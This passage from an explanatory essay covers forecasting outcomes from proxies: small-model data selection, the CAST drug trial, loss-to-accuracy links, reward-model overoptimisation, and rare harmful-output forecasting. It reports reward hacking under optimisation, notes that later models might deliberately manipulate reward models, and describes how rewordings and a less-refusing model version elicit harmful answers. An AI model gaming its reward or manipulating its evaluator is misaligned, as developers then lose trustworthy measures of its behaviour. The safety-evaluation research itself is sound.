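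Such a large gain from a simple change suggests that some of the reversals blamed on scale come from poor settings. However, Wang's group proved the result only for a much simpler kind of model and tested only training that uses each text once. Training with a tiny learning rate also mainly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text, so a developer has to choose the test text carefully.

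Patel and colleagues used the smallest models of all. They gave the models worked solutions, written by a stronger model, to the benchmark questions in the DataDecide collection. At each point in a solution, they checked whether the next word was among the model's top five predictions, and gave common words more weight. A model with 4 million parameters can't solve the problems, but it can still predict the words of a solution with more or less success. With about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, this measure ranked more than 85% of pairs of training sets correctly. Ranking them by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy.

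| Study | Compute saved per model | Agreement with the large models |
|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues, benchmark scores | about 40 times | about 80% of pairs |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, loss | 175 times | strong correlation on six test sets |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, loss | 370 times | weaker on two of the six |
| Wang and colleagues, standard learning rate | about 40 to 120 times | rank correlation below 0.75 |
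| Wang and colleagues, tiny learning rate | about 40 to 120 times | rank correlation above 0.92 |
| Patel and colleagues, following worked solutions | about 100,000 times | over 85% of pairs |

The result in the last row is almost too good, and may be partly luck, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 versions of their measure after comparing them all with the known ranking at 1 billion parameters. Searching thousands of climate variables for a correlation carries the same risk. Another of their experiments shows roughly how much this can matter. They ranked 18 finished models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. When they chose the best single measure using the results from all six, its average rank correlation was 0.62. When they chose it on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, the correlation was 0.54. For combinations of three measures, it fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

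Even with a loss of that size, the method would still do much better than guessing. Applying the same measure, unchanged, to new training sets would show whether the loss is that large. But the large models in these four studies of training text have at most about a billion parameters. A developer who relies on the studies to choose text for a model a hundred times bigger assumes that rankings carry over from one billion parameters to a hundred billion as well as they do from a few million to one billion.

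## Checking whether the proxy still tracks the outcome

Predicting a proxy correctly is only useful if the proxy still tracks the outcome. A proxy can stop tracking the outcome even while it behaves exactly as expected, as doctors found when they treated irregular heartbeats in the 1980s.

### Drugs that suppressed the warning sign

Many people who survive a heart attack have early, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors expected drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives. They were using the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint for death.

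The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to the trial's registry entry, reposted in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinics began assigning patients in June 1987. Every patient first took the drugs openly. The 1,727 who responded then received either a drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favoured the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already responded to them.

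NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The drugs were expected to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients on the drugs died from them, compared with 16 on placebo.

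The organisers stopped both drugs in April 1989 and continued with a third, moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that they ended that part early too, because more patients were dying on the drug even though it suppressed the extra beats. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these beats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase deaths.

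All three drugs slow the electrical signals in heart muscle by blocking the sodium channels that carry them. The usual explanation for the deaths is that slower signals can circle around the scar left by a heart attack, and the heart then stops pumping. On this account, the drugs removed the extra beats but made a much more dangerous rhythm more likely.

### Why correlation between patients is not enough

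In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 patients have many extra heartbeats and a 10% risk of dying within a year. The other 600 have few extra beats and a 2% risk, so 52 deaths are expected. Doctors then give the 400 a drug that leaves all of them with few extra beats.

| Why the beats go with death | Risk for the 400 on the drug | Deaths among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The beats cause the deaths | 2% | 20 |
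| A scarred heart causes both | 10% | 52 |
| A scarred heart causes both, and the drug adds a risk of its own | 14% | 68 |

Records of untreated patients look the same in all three cases. A study of a million such patients would measure the correlation between beats and death very precisely, but it would not help doctors tell which case is true.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that separates them. A surrogate S should predict the true outcome T, and it should also capture the whole effect of the treatment Z:

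P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In words, patients with the same surrogate value should have the same risk whether or not they received the treatment. The first row of the table meets this condition, because patients with few extra beats have a 2% risk with or without the drug. The second row does not, because their risk is 10% if the drug suppressed their other extra beats and 2% if they never had many.

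The criterion is hard to use. Checking it requires a trial that recorded deaths among people taking the drug, and anyone who has that trial no longer needs the surrogate. This is another instance of the extrapolator's circle. A surrogate may also seem to pass only because the trial was small and too few people died to reveal a real difference between treated and untreated patients. And a surrogate that passes for one drug can fail for another that has a side effect the surrogate doesn't reflect.

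### Comparing whole trials

A more practical method uses many past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The analyst estimates the treatment's effect on each in every trial, then checks whether the two effects are correlated across trials (the *trial-level correlation*). Because each trial assigned its treatment at random, a shared cause such as a scarred heart is less likely to produce this correlation than one between individual patients.

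Here are six invented trials of similar drugs that lower some marker in the blood.

| Trial | Reduction in the marker | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% |
| C | 15% | 6% |
| D | 20% | 11% |
| E | 25% | 11% |
| F | 30% | 15% |

The least-squares line predicts a reduction in deaths of 0.49 times the reduction in the marker, with an R² of 0.94. If a new drug lowers the marker by 20% in a seventh trial, the prediction interval described earlier runs from 5.9% to 13.5% fewer deaths. If it lowers the marker by 5%, the interval runs from 6.7% fewer deaths to 1.9% more, so the drug might be harmful.

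The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts some benefit. Here it is about 8.4%, where the lower end of the interval reaches zero. If the six trials were scattered twice as far from the same line, R² would still be fairly high, at 0.80, but the threshold would rise to about 15.5%. The threshold is more useful than R² for deciding whether to approve a drug because it is in the same units as the drug's measured effect.

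This calculation treats every trial as equally precise, whereas real analyses give more weight to large trials. It also covers only drugs that work like the six in the table. Predicting the outcome for a drug that lowers the marker by a different mechanism would mean crossing a system gap as well.

Doctors may have extrapolated carelessly from CAST itself. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that they extended the trial's finding of harm from people who had survived a heart attack to people with several other heart conditions, without direct data on them. An untested assumption of harm can also be wrong and can deprive patients of a useful drug.

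### From loss to a right answer

Pretraining loss is the usual proxy for a language model's abilities. Developers can forecast it well, as they did for GPT-4, but users care whether the model answers correctly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the four-step calculation that connects loss to correct answers on multiple-choice questions.

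1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. This is closely related to the loss.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the probability itself.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed answers, to get the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

Step 3 takes the wrong answers into account. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question has a 40% share of the probability. If the other three have 20% each, the model picks the correct answer. If one of them has the remaining 60%, the model picks that one and is wrong. The loss can improve while the answer gets worse, as an invented pair of models shows.

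| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 1% | 4% |
| Probability of the best wrong answer | 0.5% | 5% |
| Probability of the other two, together | 0.5% | 1% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Share of the correct answer | 50% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model is better at predicting text. It has learned that someone might write either of the leading answers, so it gives both a higher probability.

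Schaeffer's group measured how much this matters using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at step 1. Step 2 did not change rank correlations. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and step 4 lowered the correlations further.

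Researchers sometimes replace accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's shares and the ideal shares of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. It changes gradually, while accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 on each question. But the Brier score is calculated from the shares in step 3, so it can't recover the information lost in that step, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did not restore the relation with compute.

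A forecaster could in principle predict the probability of each wrong answer separately. Encouragingly, Schaeffer's group found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute grew. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The group leaves open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

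### Smooth changes that look sudden

A benchmark score can also jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy on each step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing the task | Expected successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
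| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 70 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 181 |

Someone who tracked only completed tasks would probably see no successes from the model with an accuracy of 0.5. They might conclude that it lacked the ability, and then be surprised by the successes two models later.

This calculation is central to a dispute over *emergent abilities*. Jason Wei and colleagues used the term in 2022 for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. All-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress, and a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on a small test. With a smoother metric or more test questions, some of the jumps became steady curves.

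Better metrics do not remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays near chance until the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and only then becomes predictable. If so, a developer whose models are all above that loss has no trend to extrapolate, whichever metric they use.

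Even when the metric explains a jump, the jump may still matter to users. A program with one broken step out of ten doesn't run, so the sudden rise from 3% to 35% accurately describes when the model becomes useful. Accuracy on each step is better for extrapolation, but the all-or-nothing score often better describes what people will get.

Converting accuracy on each step into a task completion rate can introduce large errors. If a forecaster predicts an accuracy of 0.9 on each step of a ten-step task, and the true value is between 0.88 and 0.92, the chance of completing the task is between 28% and 43%. The assumption that errors on different steps are independent matters even more. Suppose the model gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy on each step is still 0.9, but it completes 90% of tasks instead of 35%.

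### How many benchmarks scale predictably

If the link between loss and scores were reliable, a forecaster could measure both on small models, predict the large model's loss and estimate its score from that. Several groups had reported that benchmark scores form a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how common this is by re-examining 46 tasks from one of those studies, by Samir Gadre and colleagues.

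Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly along such a line. Of the other 28, some got worse as the loss fell, some improved and then got worse, some stayed flat before rising abruptly, some showed no trend, and some were too noisy to interpret. These tasks included well-known benchmarks.

The text used to measure the loss also changed the conclusions. To compare models trained on different texts, developers have to measure every model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared the HellaSwag scores of models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When the loss was measured on C4, both groups of models lay on one curve of score against loss. When it was measured on computer code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 scored much better at the same loss. On another benchmark, CoQA, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text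 appeared better.

They then compared ten tasks that both Gadre's group and DataDecide had used, and found three where the trends differed between the two sets of models. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models but went up and down in Gadre's, which were given fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range. That is a reason to be careful with the 39%, since some of the irregular tasks may have a trend that a wider range of models would reveal.

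A group at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, C the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

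The formula produces an S-shaped curve. In an invented example with α = 0.2, a model that scores 1% would score 5% with ten times as much compute. Further tenfold increases would raise its score to 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74%. The curve has no breaks, and the largest gains come in the middle.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on twelve benchmarks. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. On LBPP, a hard programming test, the forecasts missed by only 1.5 points, but the score was so low that this was 13% of it.

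A more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve had an average error of 2.5 points, slightly worse than the simpler formula, but it did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. So neither shape is clearly better on these data, and the two could give quite different predictions further out.

The paper reports that its direct method extrapolates better than the usual two-stage method, which predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Each stage has its own error, and the second stage is fitted to the output of the first. The two-stage method is still useful when a forecast fails, because it shows whether the error was in the predicted loss or in the link between loss and score.

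### Why the findings are compatible

Lourie and colleagues cite three groups, including Gadre's and Du's, who found that models with the same pretraining loss tend to have the same benchmark scores, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. This is compatible with the 39%, because it only means that models of different sizes lie on one curve, which can have any shape. If scores fall and then rise as the loss improves, models with equal losses still have equal scores, but a forecaster who extends the falling part will be wrong.

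The finding also holds only while the training data stay the same. A model trained mostly on code and a model trained mostly on novels can have the same average loss on a third text but very different abilities. This is why the comparison of C4 and RedPajama depended on the text used to measure the loss.

Krajewski's group made the problem easier in ways a developer can copy. For the main test, they kept the mixture of training text and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They chose popular benchmarks and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which removes the flat stretch before a score starts to rise. Lourie's group counted a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise as irregular because a straight line can't describe it, but an S-shaped formula can once the rise has begun.

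Schaeffer's results mostly concern single questions, while Krajewski's concern averages over whole benchmarks. Average accuracy can follow a smooth curve even when some questions flip from right to wrong as models grow, because the total can still rise steadily if more questions flip the other way. But you can't calculate average accuracy from the average probability of the correct answer because, as Schaeffer's group warns, changes in the probabilities of the wrong answers do not cancel out in an average.

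The evidence supports short forecasts under fixed conditions. A developer can expect a forecast for a run several times larger to be off by a few points if the training text stays the same and existing models already score well above chance. If the largest model still scores at chance, none of these methods can predict when the score will rise. A developer who changes the training text should train a few small models on the new text and check whether they fall on the old curve of scores against loss before using that curve. Even an accurate forecast of the score doesn't establish the benchmark's construct validity, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes as whether a benchmark reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

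### When people optimise the proxy

The link between proxy and outcome is more likely to break when someone selects or trains for a high value of the proxy than when a forecaster only observes it, because there are usually ways to raise a proxy without improving the outcome. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

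AI developers face this problem whenever they train a language model to give answers that people like. People can't rate every answer, so developers ask them to compare some pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which one a person would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this goes on. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score, which they call the gold reward, serves as the true outcome. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained the proxies on most of these. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

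The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To put both methods on a common scale, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is

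KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

R = d (α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the true reward rises at first and β is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading.

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). In an invented example, α = 1, β = 0.25 and the proxy score is 1.2d. The true reward then peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 148 answers.

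| Number of answers, n | d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. Someone who stopped measuring at n = 10 and assumed that the true reward would stay at the same fraction of the proxy score would predict a true reward of 2.2 at n = 60,000, more than three times the real figure, even with a perfect forecast of the proxy score. The error would come entirely from assuming that the fraction stays constant.

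Gao's group chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on held-out data up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. How far this test extrapolated depends on the variable, as it did for ships. The upper limit rose by a factor of 60 in n but only 1.3 in d.

### Why the true reward falls

Part of the gap between proxy and true reward is ordinary noise. The highest proxy score is usually inflated by chance error, just as the tasks METR labels as longest tend to have overestimated lengths.

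This kind of noise can't explain a fall in the true reward. If the errors vary as much as the true rewards and both follow bell curves, the true reward keeps growing, but half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to optimisation pushing the answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may continue to favour length even when the answers are so long that people would dislike them.

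The optimiser itself causes this change of regime. Doctors learned from records of untreated patients that those with fewer extra heartbeats had a lower risk. Drugs then produced patients who had few extra heartbeats but were unlike the patients in those records. Similarly, a reward model is trained on ordinary answers and then used to score answers that were selected because it overrates them.

The paper gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold reward was itself a flawed proxy for what people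 want. Gao's group acknowledges more generally that its curves do not capture the gap between labels and human intent.

Better proxies delayed the problem. Larger reward models had smaller values of β and higher peaks. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the peak came. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

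Retraining the reward model along the way should help more. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and collects fresh comparisons for each, the reinforcement learning formula implies a gain of βd log k. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the reward from a single round peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5 and falls to 0.55 by d = 9. Four rounds would give 3.0 at the same distance. Gao's group derived this gain but didn't test it. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the gain can't keep growing with k forever. But the reasoning is sound, because each round measures the proxy again in the range where the developer is about to use it.

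### What later work found

Some newer methods, which train a language model directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, and that its typical error is half that of a quadratic curve. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the models were exploiting.

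Other groups tried combining several reward models, or lowering the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews this work and reports that such methods reduce the harm. Combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of one paper it cites, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues.

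Aouad's group also filled a hole in the original results. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. The new experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold reward that any amount of best-of-n selection could reach. This peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten versions of the experiment. (The logarithm of M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest proxies.)

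√(log M) grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 40%, and another 500-fold increase would raise it by only 22%. More data therefore allows a little more optimisation, but no realistic amount removes the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also derived a rule for how far to optimise against the proxy. In a simplified model, where the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve, the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Their upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly three to ten times as many answers. A developer still has to find the limit's starting value, because the rule only describes how the limit grows.

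They found each peak using the gold reward, which developers don't have in practice, and they have not yet tested the rule with human raters. Gao's group also warns that the curves may break down if later models deliberately manipulate the reward model, which none of the group's models was capable enough to do.

A developer can still look for the peak by asking people to rate a sample of answers at several strengths of optimisation. Suppose the earlier table gives true rewards in standard deviations across answers. The drop from the peak to n = 1,000 is about 0.05, and a developer would need about 7,000 ratings at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting it. The drop from the peak to n = 60,000 is 0.34, which would take only about 140 ratings at each setting. Developers will therefore often overshoot the peak slightly without noticing, but this loses little true reward. They can catch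 a serious overshoot with relatively few ratings if they keep collecting human ratings after the proxy score starts to look good.

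## Predicting behaviour in use from a limited test set

Anyone who tests a model before release, including human raters, sees only a sample of its answers. Users send far more queries than any tester can, so they run into failures too rare to appear in the test. They also send a different mix of queries, which may include kinds the testers never thought of.

The two differences need separate corrections. It is easier to start with the number of queries and assume for now that users ask the same kinds of things as testers.

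### What a clean test shows

If a model fails on each query independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n queries can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The earlier figure of 1 in 8,000 for a tumour-free experiment on 24,192 mice came from this rule.

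If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show that a million uses will cause fewer than one failure on average.

The rule also needs independent trials. A developer who asks 100 questions 30 times each has 3,000 answers but only 100 questions. If one question in 200 always makes the model fail, there is a 61% chance that the test includes no such question. The developer would then report a rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 0.5%.

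The rule is weak partly because it uses only whether each trial failed. Also measuring how close each trial came to failing gives more information to extrapolate from. Engineers do this when they estimate the risk of rare floods from past water levels.

### Floods larger than any on record

Suppose a town wants a wall that will hold back a flood expected once in 1,000 years, but has only 50 years of river records. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. An engineer takes the highest flow of each year and fits a curve to those peaks. With one common choice, the Gumbel distribution, the flow that the river exceeds once in T years on average is

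x(T) = μ − β log(−log(1 − 1/T)),

where μ and β are fitted constants and the logarithms are natural. For large T this is almost μ + β log T. In an invented river with μ = 1,000 and β = 200 cubic metres per second, the 10-year flood is 1,450, the 100-year flood 1,920 and the 1,000-year flood 2,380. Each tenfold increase in T adds about 460, so the engineer can extend a straight line.

The theory supports this because, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of only three shapes, whatever distribution the draws came from. One is the Gumbel. In another, each tenfold increase in T adds more than the last, and in the third, each adds less and the value approaches a ceiling. Fifty peaks are often too few to show which shape is right, so some model-form uncertainty remains.

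The method also has three requirements. The peaks must be independent, so two peaks from one storm count as one. Conditions must stay the same, and they change if builders pave the fields upstream, because rain then runs off faster. And the record must contain enough of the extreme events that matter.

The last condition is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose melting snow causes the highest flow in most years, but once in 80 years a hurricane causes a far larger flood. A 50-year record has a 53% chance of containing no hurricane. Its points may then lie on a straight line that describes only snowmelt.

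### From floods to harmful answers

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this theory to language models. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 199 times and comply the next time. Each query therefore has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. This measures how close a query came to causing a failure, even if the tester never saw one.

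The probability of a harmful answer is often above zero even when a single answer looks safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

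An automated judge labelled the answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The judge seems to be more accurate than that, because it flagged answers for only 18% of requests to Olmo. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the 74% for Llama, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's answers.

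The forecast takes five steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, which makes a straight line possible.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of queries that exceed each one. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score and 2/1,000 at the second highest.
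4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to those ten points.
5. For n queries in use, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.7%, and the score on the fitted line rises by 0.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

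| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.60 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | −1.30 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.70 | 13% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failure from the worst one. Someone who finds the worst of a million queries and repeats it will get a failure about once in every eight attempts.

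The worst query also accounts for only a small part of the total risk. On the same line, if users sent each of the million queries once, the thousand worst would together produce about 15 harmful answers, and the worst query would account for 0.13 of those. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very likely to cause one.

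### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Using four of Anthropic's models, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from test sets of 100 to 1,000. In most of this work, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A developer can get this probability from the model without sampling.

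The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small even when the ratios were huge, and the average absolute error was always below 0.02. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten did worse, with an average miss of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve's forecasts were also too low more often, which is the worse mistake for safety (72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line).

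The method did much better on a smaller and more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

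These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and ten points determine the whole line, so one unusual query can tilt it. The reason for expecting a line at all is also fairly weak. Jones and colleagues rely on an analogy with scaling laws, in which searching more queries for the worst one resembles training for longer. This analogy is a reason to try the formula, but not the kind of licensing fact that Norton asks for.

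*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of forecast error. The first is noise from the small sample of queries in the test, which tends to make forecasts too high when S is estimated in the usual way. The second is a curved tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third is the absence from the test set of a rare kind of query that users will send, which makes the forecast too low, as with the missing hurricane.

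In one experiment, prompts optimised to extract a password made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the rare kind, a better method of extrapolating from them can't help.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 63.

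The paper proposes training the model until its tail follows the line, which cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. As the paper acknowledges, this training exposes the risk score to Goodhart's law, so a developer who does it needs a second measurement not used in the training.

### Small changes in wording

The first step of the forecast can be expensive, because estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to every query. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer a weight equal to

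(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original would give it 0.002% of the time. Each occurrence then counts as 1/10,000 of an answer. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 500, or 0.002%, which matches the original's rate. Plain sampling from the original would take 50,000 answers to produce it once on average. In the reported experiments, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

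One experiment measured how much the wording of a harmful request affects the chance of a harmful answer. A second model rewrote 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering it harmfully. For a version asking how to spread such beliefs "most potently", the chance was 19%. That was the worst of the 25 rewrites, so it isn't typical, but shifts of several factors of ten were common. A low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

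Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewritten queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easy test because the second set is little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both. Leaving out whole requests, as with the groups of similar tasks in cross-validation, would better show how well the method predicts behaviour on untested questions.

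### Correcting for a different mix

When users ask about different things than testers do, a developer can sometimes reweight the test results. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is legitimate. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call a result *transportable* if researchers can carry it from an experiment in one population to another where they can only observe. In the simplest case, the transport formula is

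P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

Here y is the outcome, z is the group a case belongs to, and the star marks the target population. do(x) means that someone sets x, for example by releasing a new model, instead of observing who happened to use it. The formula multiplies each group's result in the experiment by that group's share of the target population, then adds up the products.

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on chat questions and coding tasks.

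| | Failure rate in tests | Share of tests | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| Coding | 2% | 10% | 50% |

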